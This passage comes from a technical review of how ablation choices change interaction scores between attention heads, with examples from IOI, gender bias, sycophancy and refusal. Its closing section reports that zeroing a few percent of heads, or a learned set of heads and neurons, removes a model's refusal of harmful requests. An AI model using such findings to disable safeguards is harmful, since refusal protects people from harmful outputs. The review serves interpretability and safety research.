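| MLP2, MLP3 | −0.134 | −0.087 |

All six pair scores have the same sign in both columns, and their order from most synergistic to most redundant is also the same. The sizes differ by as much as 46%, for MLP1 and MLP3, but the redundancy that contradicted the chain hypothesis remains. This is direct and somewhat reassuring evidence about pair scores, but both columns use the same altered prompts, so the comparison only tests the change from individual activations to their average. Replacing components with zeros, or with activations from prompts altered in another way, could change the scores more.

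### Two altered prompts for the same sentence

For IOI, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested two altered prompts. One swaps the two names, so that "John" becomes the right answer. The other is the three-name prompt from their main experiment. For each prompt, they ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with three names.

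The two effects of a head differ by its INT, so the weaker agreement means that interactions change the ranking much more when the altered prompt has three names. (The correlation doesn't measure the size of INT, since an equal INT for every head would leave the order unchanged.)

The three-name prompt has no repeated name, so the duplicate-token and induction heads have nothing to detect and the S-inhibition heads have no name to suppress. These heads therefore have little effect in denoising and a large INT.

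Swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated, so the model detects a duplicate in both prompts, but the name it should output changes. A head that mainly signals that some name is repeated has nearly the same activation in both runs, so exchanging the two activations has little effect in either direction. With this prompt, all four induction heads would fall outside the top 26 by noising, including L5H5, which ranks second among all heads with the three-name prompt.

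The synergy of +0.503 between L5H5 and the S-inhibition head L8H6 should also shrink greatly with swapped names, because they change the activations less. A researcher who used only the swap could mistakenly conclude that L5H5 takes no part in the task, when the result would mean only that L5H5 does much the same thing whichever name is repeated.

Results from other tasks follow the same pattern. The correlation is 0.996 for subject–verb agreement, where the altered prompt changes one word from singular to plural, and 0.513 for the task with years. These two tasks differ in more than their altered prompts, so the IOI comparison is cleaner. The disagreement doesn't shrink in larger models within the GPT-2 family. With three-name prompts, the IOI correlation falls to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

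### Two accounts of the backup heads

Wang and colleagues list eight backup name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how ablating each one affects the logit difference, both with the three name movers intact and with them ablated. For each backup, the difference between these two effects is its pair difference with the three name movers as one unit.

| Backup head | Drop when ablated, name movers kept | Drop when ablated, name movers ablated | Pair difference |
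|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | −0.359 | 0.237 | −0.596 |
| L10H2 | 0.052 | 0.312 | −0.260 |
| L10H6 | 0.177 | 0.274 | −0.097 |
| L11H9 | 0.045 | 0.111 | −0.066 |
| L9H7 | 0.336 | 0.364 | −0.028 |
| L10H1 | 0.110 | 0.127 | −0.017 |
| L9H0 | −0.024 | −0.015 | −0.009 |
| L10H10 | 0.113 | 0.098 | +0.015 |

L11H2 and L10H2 account for about four fifths of the total redundancy. The last three heads hardly respond, which is odd because Wang and colleagues describe them as behaving much like ordinary name movers.

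*Conditional Co-Ablation* seems to contradict this, since its ranking by growth recovers the documented backups with an AUC of 0.941. Part of the contradiction is only apparent, because a group can have a high AUC even if some of its members rank low, and the method places only four of the eight backups in its top eight and six in its top twenty. The averages are also compatible. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the average effect of a backup on the logit difference rises from 0.046 to 0.102. In the table above, it rises from 0.056 to 0.189, but by only about 0.07 per head if L11H2 is left out.

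The disagreement about L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 is harder to dismiss. Six of the eight backups are in the top twenty, so at least one of these three must be among them. A variant of the method divides a head's new effect by its old one instead of subtracting, and it places all eight backups in the top twenty of 141 candidates. By that measure, the effect of each of the three heads grows more than those of at least 121 other candidates.

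In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the direct contribution of L10H6 to the logit difference rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are ablated. In the other study, the damage from ablating L10H6 rises from 0.177 to 0.274. These are different quantities, since the second includes the reactions of later heads, but both show a backup becoming more important.

The two studies differ in several ways that could matter for the three disputed heads:

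| | Vaidyanathan and colleagues | *Conditional Co-Ablation* |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | Activation from an individual three-name sentence | Zero |
| Output | Logit of the right name minus logit of the wrong one | Logits of the whole vocabulary |
| Size of an effect | Signed change, averaged over prompts | Squared change, weighted by the intact model's probabilities |
| Evidence of a backup | Growth in the effect itself | Growth compared with other heads |
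| Prompts | 1,000 pairs from the original IOI templates | 96 prompts from one template, repeated with four random seeds |

The replacement could matter because a name mover given an activation from a three-name prompt still promotes a name, though the wrong one. If later heads copy a name only when no earlier head has done so, this could keep some backup heads inactive, whereas zeroing the name movers would activate them. The choice of output measure could also matter, because a head may raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally or change the logits of other words, and the logit difference captures neither effect. Squaring counts changes in any direction, while a signed average lets opposite changes on different prompts cancel. Since the growth of the other heads averages about zero, a small increase may be enough for a high rank.

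*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how the replacement value affects recovery of the group as a whole. Its method recovered the group with an AUC of 0.941 using zeros, 0.974 using means, 0.961 using resampled activations and 0.963 using random values matched to each head's mean and spread. Ranking heads by ordinary single ablations was more sensitive to the replacement, with AUCs from 0.603 using zeros to 0.753 using means. Recovery of the group therefore doesn't depend on zeroing. However, the resampled activations came from random positions in normal IOI prompts, not from three-name sentences. A stable group score could also hide changes in three of its members.

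None of this identifies the cause, but finding it would take little compute. Testing L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 with both replacement values would take fifteen runs per prompt: one with the model intact, and seven for each replacement value. Those seven are one run with only the name movers ablated, three with one of the heads ablated, and three with one of the heads and the name movers ablated together. Each run produces all the logits, so both output measures can be computed from the same runs.

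### Whole circuits under different replacements

Several 2026 studies vary the replacement value on a larger scale, but they test whole circuits rather than pair scores. Zhang and colleagues kept a circuit active, ablated everything else, and measured how much of the model's performance remained. A score of 1 means the circuit favours the right answer by as much as the full model does, and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit. Besides IOI, they tested a small four-layer model on predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.

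| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, 26 heads found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, 402 connections found by greedy search | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| Python, 129 connections found by greedy search | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Python, 52 connections found by greedy search | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |

The choice of replacement can change which circuit looks better. For the Python task, the circuit with 52 connections is closer to the full model under mean ablation, but the one with 129 is closer under the other two methods. The replacement also affects which answers a circuit gives. On prompts where GPT-2 small picks the wrong name, the hand-found IOI circuit picks the same wrong name 15.2% of the time under mean ablation, 40.6% under resampling and 10.0% under optimal ablation. On prompts that the model gets right, the circuit matches 91.2% of its answers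 under resampling, compared with 99.5% under mean ablation.

Li and Subramani found that the choice of replacement mattered much less. They ablated circuits for six tasks in five models of up to 4 billion parameters, once with zeros and once with means. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy drops from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. Ablating these circuits lowered accuracy more than ablating random sets of the same size, by an average of 56% of the intact model's accuracy with zeros and 59% with means. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation between the two methods was lower, at 0.86 or 0.80 depending on how the researchers selected the neurons.

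The two results don't conflict. Li and Subramani removed the circuit and left the rest of the model running, whereas Zhang and colleagues removed everything except the circuit. The second experiment replaces far more activations, so the replacement values can affect the output more. Li and Subramani also selected each circuit before comparing the two ablations, so their test doesn't show whether using a different replacement would change which circuit is selected.

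Van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a transformer that proposes equations to fit numerical data. For each replacement method, they searched for the smallest set of components that still produced a given operator. When they judged circuits by accuracy, the logarithm circuit had 50 components with mean ablation and 84 with resampling, while the sine circuit had 57 and 63. When they judged by logits, the logarithm circuit had 47 components with either method, so the effect of the replacement depends on the output measured.

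The results may differ partly because some replacements remove the behaviour more thoroughly than others. When the whole encoder was ablated, sine was never among the model's three most likely operators under mean ablation. It was in the top three for 24% of the equations under resampling, and for 70% when the replacement came from a closely related operator. A method that leaves so much of the behaviour intact is a weak test of which components produce it.

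Different circuits don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn that the choice of replacement can change the recovered circuit, but they also found that repeated searches under the same conditions return different circuits. They extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models. In the four larger models, a core of connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. A size difference between circuits found with mean ablation and resample ablation is therefore weak evidence about how the model works, unless it exceeds the difference between repeated searches.

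Even if two ablation methods agreed closely about circuits, they could still disagree about pairs, because a pair difference is often a small number left after subtracting larger ones. Suppose that under zero ablation the output is 1.0 with both components, 0.6 with only the first, 0.5 with only the second and 0 with neither. Under mean ablation, the corresponding outputs are 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 and 0. The two sets of outputs have a correlation of 0.99, but the pair difference is −0.1 under zero ablation and +0.1 under mean ablation, so the same pair counts as redundant under the first method and synergistic under the second.

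The data for a proper test on pairs would not be hard to collect in small circuits. Senthil Kumar retrained models so that a behaviour relied on few connections, then ablated every pair of connections in 48 of the resulting circuits, 169,476 ablations in all. Every circuit contained at least one interacting pair. All of these ablations used replacement activations from an altered prompt. Repeating them with zeros or means would show how many of the interactions depend on the choice of replacement.

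### Can any replacement be the right one?

The replacement matters for some purposes, and the purpose can determine which one to use before anyone has seen a score. An engineer who deletes a head should replace its output with zero, because that is what the pruned model will receive. If the engineer also adds the head's average output to the layer as a fixed term, the right replacement is the mean. A researcher who wants to know which heads respond to a repeated name needs an altered prompt without one, such as the three-name sentence, which was made for that purpose.

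A single replacement is much harder to defend when the goal is to explain a model in general. The replacement should carry no information about the task, occur in normal use and combine naturally with the state of the other components. Zero carries no information but may never occur. An activation from another prompt does occur, but it carries information from that prompt and doesn't match the state of the other components. A mean or trained constant removes the variation between prompts, but the model may never produce that value.

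Resampling is the best justified of the four options because it inserts only activations that the model produces. But the score still depends on which activation is inserted. In the multiplication example, component 1 could have activations of 0, 1 and 2 on three ordinary prompts. All three would be realistic replacements, but the pair's score would be +1 with the first, 0 with the second and −1 with the third.

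## Does it matter which output is measured and how components are grouped?

Even when the context and replacement value are fixed, a pair score depends on which output is measured. For example, say a model chooses between two answers, and each of two components adds 2 to the logit difference, which is 0 when both are ablated. Running the model with neither component, each one alone, and both gives logit differences of 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the pair difference is 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. The same runs give probabilities of 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, so the pair difference is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The components look redundant in probabilities only because a probability cannot exceed 1, which leaves the second component less room to raise it.

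### One pair on four scales

The sign also depends on the model's starting logit difference. In the table, each component again adds 2 to the logit difference, and accuracy is 1 if the right answer has the higher logit. The last four columns give the pair difference on each scale.

| Logit difference with neither, one and both kept | Logit difference | Probability | Log-probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
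| −3, −1, +1 | 0 | +0.24 | −0.74 | +1 |
| −1, +1, +3 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.74 | −1 |

The pair looks like a perfect AND gate in the first row and a perfect OR gate in the second when the output is accuracy, even though neither component affects how much the other adds to the logit difference. When the output is log-probability, the components look redundant in both rows because log-probability rises more and more slowly as the logit difference grows.

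Averaging accuracy over many questions smooths the threshold at which an answer changes, but that threshold can still produce interactions. Butler and colleagues scored Llama's heads by accuracy on 120 history questions, so some of the interactions they found may come from questions where the model was close to changing its answer.

### What a change of scale can remove

Epidemiologists know this problem well. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, illustrate it with the risk of lung cancer, given here per 10,000 people:

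| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 11 | 67 |
| Smokers | 95 | 450 |

The pair difference is 450 − 95 − 67 + 11 = +299, which indicates synergy. But asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and by only 4.7 for smokers, so the interaction is negative on a logarithmic scale. The plain difference is the right measure for deciding whose homes to clear of asbestos first, because clearing smokers' homes prevents 355 cases per 10,000 people, compared with 56 for non-smokers. VanderWeele and Knol add that two factors that both affect an outcome always interact on at least one of these two scales, so finding an interaction on some scale shows little more than that both factors affect the outcome.

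Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. They point out that no transformation can remove a reversal, such as when a treatment helps men but harms women.

The pair difference is the effect of i with j kept minus its effect with j ablated. An increasing change of scale can change the size of either effect but not its sign. If i helps in one case and hurts in the other, the pair difference therefore has the same sign on every increasing scale. The same holds if i has no effect in only one of the two cases, which VanderWeele and Knol call a pure interaction. If neither component's effect reverses or vanishes, some increasing scale removes the interaction.

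An AND gate is synergistic and an OR gate is redundant on every increasing output scale, because both are pure interactions. When any two of three components are enough to produce an output, each pair is synergistic if the third component is absent and redundant if it is present, and no change of scale can remove this switch.

Gates in real models are rarely so exact. If the four outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1.1, rescaling can remove the interaction, but only if the new scale makes the step from 1 to 1.1 as large as the step from 0 to 1. Berrington de González and Cox warn against using a scale that nobody can interpret just to make effects additive.

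Interactions that a change of scale can remove are common in at least one field, genetics. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, examined 188 statistically significant interactions between sex and genetic scores for traits such as height. Of these, 23.4% became non-significant when the traits were log-transformed, and 46.3% became non-significant under at least one power transformation. The interactions for height vanished on the log scale, while most of those for testosterone remained, as expected for a hormone whose biology differs between the sexes.

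Some interactions in the IOI circuit pass the reversal test. For example, the backup head L11H2 hurts performance in the intact model but helps without the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the negative name mover L10H7 also lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model but raises it by 0.27 without the name movers. No increasing transformation of these average logit differences can remove either interaction.

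The synergy between the S-inhibition heads and the heads that supply them is less secure. *The geometry of G × E* proves that if effects are additive on some scale, a convex transformation (one that gets steeper as the output rises) can create interactions in only one direction relative to the separate effects. It makes two helpful components synergistic and gives a helpful and a harmful component a negative pair difference. All 36 S-inhibition pairs with the helpful earlier heads are synergistic, and all eight with the harmful negative name movers have negative differences, so a single convex transformation could in principle explain the signs of all 44 pairs. Ruling that out would require analyzing the sizes of the differences or finding a reversal within one of the pairs.

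The reversal test applies only when the analyst averages over prompts first and then rescales the average. Rescaling each prompt before averaging gives prompts different weights and can change the sign. The test also requires the new output to be a function of the old one. The probability of "Mary" over the whole vocabulary is not a function of the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". A head that raises both names' logits equally makes "Mary" more probable but leaves the logit difference unchanged, so switching between these outputs changes what is measured as well as the scale.

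### Which output fits which question

Logits are the natural choice for studying mechanism because they are a linear function of the residual stream, apart from layer normalisation. An interaction in logits therefore can't come from the final conversion to probabilities. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, adds that logits reveal when a component lowers an answer's logit, an effect that can be invisible in the answer's probability once that is near zero.

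Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the heads they detected on IOI depended on which output they measured. They restored each head's normal activation in a run with swapped names and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected both negative name movers using the logit difference, but only one using probability. The right name is already improbable in the altered run, so a negative name mover has little room to lower its probability further. They recommend the logit difference, although they detected only one of the three name movers with either measure in this test.

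The logit difference is also the log-odds of one name against the other, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes. Log-odds have no ceiling, which matters when a model is nearly certain. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) points out that a rise from 99% to 99.9999% changes the log-probability by only 0.01, even though it requires a large change in the logits. The same rise is about 9.2 in log-odds.

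Log-probability is still the right output if a researcher wants to know what a pair of heads contributes to the training objective, because language models learn to predict text by maximising it. In that case, the way log-probability flattens near certainty is part of what the researcher wants to measure.

Probability is a good measure for questions about what users will see. If an application samples answers at random, the difference between 50% and 88% matters far more than the difference between 99% and 99.9999%. Probability is also convenient when many answers are correct. In the task with years, any later year is acceptable, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) subtracts the total probability of the wrong years from that of the right ones. Converting the total for the right years to log-odds avoids the ceiling.

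Accuracy measures how many test items a pruned model gets right. It is better suited to a final check of a proposed circuit than to a search for interactions, because a head can change the logits a lot without changing any answer.

Reporting more than one output takes almost no extra compute, since every run already produces all the logits. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends log-odds as the default for outcomes between 0 and 1, and reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. The same policy would suit interactions between attention heads.

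### When the value function fixes the sign in advance

For some outputs, interaction scores can have only one sign, whatever the model computes. Fumagalli and colleagues describe a value function that measures how much of the output's variance a set of variables explains. If the variables are independent, the dividend of a pair is the variance of its interaction, which can't be negative. For example, if two components are each kept independently half of the time, AND and OR both have a total variance of 3/16. Each component alone explains 1/16, so the pair gets +1/16 in both cases. The score therefore measures the strength of the interaction but can't distinguish synergy from redundancy.

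The value function in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) has the same limitation. Bouchaffra ran BERT, GPT-2 and TinyLlama on 500 school mathematics problems and recorded which tokens each head attended to most. The value of a set of heads is their joint entropy H, which measures how varied their combined records are. It uses neither ablation nor model output, so it describes where heads attend, not what they contribute to an answer.

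For two heads, the paper's general formula for dividends gives

H(i, j) − H(i) − H(j)

This is minus the mutual information, which is the amount of information one head's record gives about the other's. Mutual information is never negative, so no pair can have a positive dividend. But the paper's formula for pairs, H(i) + H(j) − H(i, j), reverses every sign and so can never give a negative dividend. The reversal probably comes from the appendix, which derives a value of minus the entropy and then writes it with a plus sign. Whichever sign is right, the paper's positive pair scores follow from the definition and would appear for any heads in any model.

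The sizes of the scores are doubtful too. Nearly all pairs of heads in BERT's first layer score 6.215, which is ln 500, the highest entropy 500 samples can have. Samples reach this maximum when no two are the same. Each record is a sequence of token positions, so it is probably unique to its problem. Both heads and their combination then have an entropy of ln 500, and the mutual information is ln 500 + ln 500 − ln 500 = ln 500. A list numbering the problems from 1 to 500 would get the same score with any of these heads. The occasional score of 6.204 would result if one head produced identical records for four pairs of problems.

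Bouchaffra's main finding is that every triple has a negative dividend, which the paper interprets as higher-order redundancy. Saturation would produce this result regardless of what the heads do. Under saturation, the triple score for heads 0, 1 and 2 in GPT-2's first layer would equal minus the entropy of head 1, the one head with noticeably lower entropy. The reported score is −5.403, close in magnitude to the lowest pair scores in that layer, which are about 5.4.

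The paper also reports that removing the 20% of GPT-2's heads with the lowest importance scores raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, compared with about 38.0 for random removal. The importance score is a head's entropy plus half the sum of its pair scores. If the joint entropies are saturated, a head's score in a layer of n heads equals n/2 times its own entropy plus a constant. The ranking would then depend only on single heads, so the pruning result would not be evidence for the interactions. If the pair scores had the sign given by the general formula, the factor would be (4 − n)/2. For GPT-2's 12 heads per layer, that is −4 instead of +6, so the same data would reverse the ranking.

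### Merging and splitting components

Grouping changes which interactions exist at all. If an analyst merges i and j, so that every run keeps or ablates them together, then in any context

effect of the merged component = effect of i + effect of j + pair difference

When two components are grouped into one, the group's effect is the sum of their individual effects and their interaction. This is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for an AND gate and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for an OR gate, so the group's effect no longer distinguishes synergy from redundancy.

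Merging can also make other components look irrelevant. Suppose components 1, 2 and 3 have the same role, and it takes any two of them to produce an output. If the analyst merges 1 and 2, the merged component produces the output by itself, so component 3 has no effect and no interactions. If the analyst merges 2 and 3 instead, component 1 looks irrelevant.

Splitting a component has the opposite effect. Suppose a head adds 2 to the residual stream, and a later neuron outputs max(0, x − 1), where x is the amount it receives. As a single component, the head raises the neuron's output by 1. If the analyst splits the head's output into two parts of 1 each, neither part alone changes the neuron's output, and their pair difference is +1. With parts of 2 and 0, the pair difference is 0. If the neuron instead outputs min(x, 1), two equal parts have a pair difference of −1, so the two halves of the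 same head count as redundant with each other.

The choice of split matters even without interactions. Suppose a component writes one number that varies between prompts but that no later layer reads, and another that later layers read but that never varies. Replacing the component's whole activation with its activation on another prompt does not change the model's output. But an analyst could split the activation along the two diagonals, so that each part contains some of both numbers. Replacing one part then raises the second number and replacing the other lowers it by the same amount, so both parts seem to matter even though their joint effect is zero. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, which compares patching whole components with patching single directions inside them, warns of an "interpretability illusion" in such experiments.

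Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. A dictionary trained with different settings can divide the same activation differently, and the interactions between its features would then differ too.

Splitting a component also changes the scores of components that the analyst did not split. If components i and k form an AND gate, each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If the analyst splits i into two parts that are both necessary, the result is a three-way AND, and the value of k falls to 1/3.

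### Evidence from different units

Experiments on layers confirm that grouping matters in trained models. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda restored several adjacent MLP layers together on factual prompts and compared the result with the sum of the single-layer effects. Certain layers stood out more when layers were restored together. By the merging formula, any gap between the two results consists of interactions among the layers in the group. But when the output is a probability, part of the gap may come from the scale, since probabilities rise faster as they move away from zero.

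Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested a much coarser grouping on IOI, with the 26 circuit heads as one component and the other 118 heads as another. Ablating the other heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. The pair difference is 1.44 + 1.08 = +2.52. Because the effect reverses, this synergy would remain under any increasing change of scale. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that an earlier study by Shi and others, which removed connections instead of whole heads, also found that removing everything did less damage than removing the circuit alone.

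However, measuring a head's interaction with a large group of components can hide which of them it interacts with. The three backup heads that hardly interact with the name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0) all have negative interactions with the rest of the model as a whole, so they seem to duplicate something other than the name movers.

Results can also depend on whether we patch whole components or the connections between them. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two arrangements of components A, B and C. In one, A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B reads A and boosts or cancels its signal. Patching A and B as whole components can't distinguish the two arrangements, but patching the separate connections can, because only the second has a direct connection from A to C.

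None of these experiments shows whether heads, layers, connections or features give the most stable interactions. Comparing them would require the same model, prompts, output and replacement values for every type of unit. The neuron-level results described earlier, for example, differ from the head-level ones in more than unit size.

### What would justify a grouping

Attention heads are arguably not an arbitrary choice of component. Each head has its own weights, which determine where it attends and what it copies, and an engineer can delete one without altering the others. This makes heads the right unit for pruning, but it doesn't guarantee that each head has a single function, because training can spread one function across several heads or combine several functions in one.

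The other defence of grouping heads is that they share a function. Vaidyanathan and colleagues consider this essential for interpreting interactions, because when a function is spread across many components, its scores mix several contributions and don't describe relationships between distinct mechanisms.

Weak interactions between groups are some evidence for a grouping, but the criterion is too easy to satisfy, because merging the entire model into one component leaves no other component to interact with. A fair test has to compare a proposed grouping with others that have the same number and sizes of groups.

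Members of a real functional group should also interact similarly with heads outside it. This standard supports grouping the four S-inhibition heads, which are all synergistic with every head that feeds into them. It gives little support for grouping the backup name movers, because some are strongly redundant with the name movers and others hardly interact with them.

Researchers could test all seven IOI groups together. The 26 heads form 325 pairs, and measuring every pair while keeping all other heads takes 352 runs per prompt. If the groups are real, pair scores should vary less within each combination of roles, such as name mover with S-inhibition head, than after the heads are randomly shuffled into groups of the same sizes. Repeating the comparison on a second output would show whether the grouping holds on more than one scale.

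## When decompositions disagree about safety-relevant behaviour

Developers may edit a model or approve its release based on findings about how it refuses harmful requests, why it agrees with users who are wrong (sycophancy), and which parts carry its social biases, so these findings matter more than whether GPT-2 small really has redundant name movers. The analyst's choices can change these findings too, although the evidence for this is much more limited than for IOI.

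### A hypothetical refusal mechanism

In the earlier example of five components, Shapley-Taylor ranked one pair first and the other indices ranked a different pair first. Those components could represent a refusal mechanism in which keeping both A and B adds 0.4 to the refusal score, and keeping C, D and E together adds 1.0. No real model is known to work this way.

A and B have an interaction score of 0.4 under every index, but the score for C and D depends on how much weight the index gives to contexts where E is kept.

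| Rule | Pair AB | Pair CD | Top-ranked pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 0.4 | 0 | AB |
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order two | 0.4 | 1/3 | AB |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.4 | 1/2 | CD, tied with CE and DE |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order two | 0.4 | 1/2 | CD, tied with CE and DE |
| All other components kept | 0.4 | 1 | CD, tied with CE and DE |

An analyst who can monitor only one pair would therefore choose A and B under the first two rules, but a pair from C, D and E under the others.

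The averaging indices disagree only because the 0.4 that A and B add lies between 1/3 and 1/2. Below 1/3, Shapley-Taylor, Shapley and Faith-Shap would all rank CD first, and above 1/2 they would all rank AB first. The two single-context rules disagree over a much wider range, since the dividend ranks AB first for any positive value and the test with everything else kept ranks CD first for any value below 1.

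Checking single components would correct the analyst's mistake in this case, since ablating C alone causes a drop of 1.0 and ablating A alone causes a drop of 0.4. Redundancy is more dangerous. If any one of C, D and E were enough for the 1.0, the interaction score for C and D would be 0 in the usual test, which keeps everything else intact, while the averaging indices would show the dependence.

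### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The stereotyped continuation, "was caring", makes "she" the nurse, while the alternative, "was screaming", makes "she" the farmer. They measured the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring". They then changed "she" to "he", recorded the attention weights of each head, and inserted those weights into the original run while the rest of the model ran normally.

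Replacing the weights of all heads together had an effect nearly equal to the sum of the heads' separate effects, with a difference of 0.7% to 11.3%. Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work mostly independently. In GPT-2 small, ten heads were enough to match the effect of all 144.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues later ranked the heads on this task by noising and by denoising, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.603. They write that the 2020 framework assumed no interaction, although the comparison of joint and summed effects also tested that assumption.

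Both results can be right. Most heads hardly affect the bias, so tiny interactions can change their ranking and lower the correlation. Large interactions of opposite sign can also cancel, leaving a small total. In the IOI circuit, the summed and joint effects of the 26 heads differ by only 19%, despite the strong redundancy of the name mover L9H9. The experiments also differ, because the 2020 study replaced only a head's attention weights, whereas activation patching replaces its whole output.

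Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the near-additivity to the similarity of the prompts, which differ by one pronoun. This can't fully explain the rankings, because the two rankings for the subject–verb agreement task agree almost perfectly even though that task also changes a single word.

The output measure matters less here. Vig and colleagues found similar results when they repeated their analysis with other measures of bias, including differences in probability, which is unsurprising for small effects. Changing the pronoun raises the probability ratio by about 25% in GPT-2 small. If two heads each multiply the ratio by 1.12, they raise it by 25.4% together, while their separate effects add up to 24%. That gap is 6% of the joint effect, even though the heads don't interact on a logarithmic scale. Much of the reported gap could therefore come from the scale.

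The choice of component had a larger effect on where the bias appeared to be. For attention heads, it was concentrated in the middle layers, and the first six heads selected were all in layers 4 and 5. For neurons, the strongest effects were in the word embeddings and the first hidden layer. An engineer deciding where to edit would get two different answers. The type of component may not be the only reason, because the neuron experiments also used different prompts, such as "The nurse said that".

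### Pairs of heads in a sycophancy study

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) test pairs more directly in *Gotta Catch them all*. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model, 948 situations with social pressure to agree. The system prompt told the model to play one of three sycophantic characters: one who values harmony, one who flatters for advantage, and one who fears conflict.

They ablated six pairs of heads for the first character, with all other heads active. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which is how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from those of the intact model. In the single-head ablations they set the head's output to zero, but they don't state outright which replacement they used in the joint ablations. Each pair difference below is the sum of the two separate divergences minus the joint divergence. This measure counts any change in the output as damage.

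| Heads | Joint divergence | Sum of separate divergences | Pair difference | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L22H9, L22H3 | 0.032 | 0.018 | −0.014 | Synergistic |
| L26H6, L22H9 | 0.018 | 0.012 | −0.006 | Synergistic |
| L26H6, L22H3 | 0.015 | 0.011 | −0.004 | Synergistic |
| L22H10, L22H11 | 0.004 | 0.019 | +0.015 | Strongly redundant |
| L22H9, L18H5 | 0.004 | 0.016 | +0.012 | Strongly redundant |
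| L22H3, L18H5 | 0.002 | 0.015 | +0.013 | Strongly redundant |

Jain and colleagues use the reverse of the labels used for IOI. They call it synergy when joint damage is larger than the sum of the individual effects, which indicates redundancy in the IOI labelling.

This is more than a difference in vocabulary, because they describe L22H10, L22H11 and L18H5 as backups that can substitute for one another, and the measurements don't fit that description. Ablating L22H10 and L22H11 separately gives divergences that sum to 0.019, so at least one of them must be 0.0095 or more. Ablating both together gives only 0.004. After ablating the head with the larger divergence, ablating the other therefore undoes part of the damage, which suggests that the two heads push the output in opposite directions.

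The interactions might even disappear with a different output measure. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift in the logits. Suppose a model is undecided between two words, and removing either of two heads shifts the logit difference by 0.2 in the same direction. Each removal gives a divergence of 0.005. Removing both shifts the logit difference by 0.4, the sum of the separate shifts, but gives a divergence of 0.020, twice the sum of the separate divergences. If the shifts were instead in opposite directions, they would cancel and the joint divergence would be 0.

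Two heads whose effects on the logits add can therefore have a ratio of joint to summed divergence anywhere from about 0 to 2. All six ratios in the study, which run from 0.16 to 1.74, are in that range, so the results are compatible with no interaction in the logits. Measuring the logits would show whether there is one.

The same doubt applies to larger groups. For the flattering character, jointly ablating the six heads the study prioritized produced 17% of the sum of their individual divergences, while ablating the top ten produced 148%. By the paper's labels, the group changes from redundant to synergistic when it grows from six heads to ten.

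Divergence also counts every change in the next token, whether or not it makes the answer less sycophantic. A language model scored how sycophantic the responses were, but the study didn't use that score for the pairs.

It is also unclear how much interaction scores depend on the value that replaces an ablated component. When Jain and colleagues ablated single heads, setting L22H10 to zero changed the output 8 to 11 times as much as setting it to its average. For L22H1, setting it to zero had about a third of the effect of setting it to its average. They report no such comparison for pairs, and all the results come from one model.

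### Attributing refusal to heads and layers

Studies of refusal mostly identify sets of components rather than score pairs. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) investigated why some reasoning models recognise a harmful request while reasoning but then answer it anyway. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal state, to predict refusal, then scored each attention head by giving the probe only that head's output.

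A linear probe adds up its inputs, so this method gives every pair of heads an interaction of exactly zero, regardless of how the model works. The evidence that the heads matter comes from a separate test. Yin and colleagues took the heads that most reduced the refusal score and set all their outputs to zero at once. Removing 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. They measured both the probe score and the model's answers, and tried sets of different sizes. They renormalised the output to keep the model stable, which may itself change what the remaining heads contribute.

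*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) searched for a whole set of heads and neurons at once by learning an on/off switch for each one. Switching one off sets its output to zero. The method found a set with 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons. Removing the set raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%, while the model kept 92.1% of its general capabilities. Any backups outside the set were therefore too weak to maintain refusal on the test prompts. But the result doesn't show which members of the set depend on each other.

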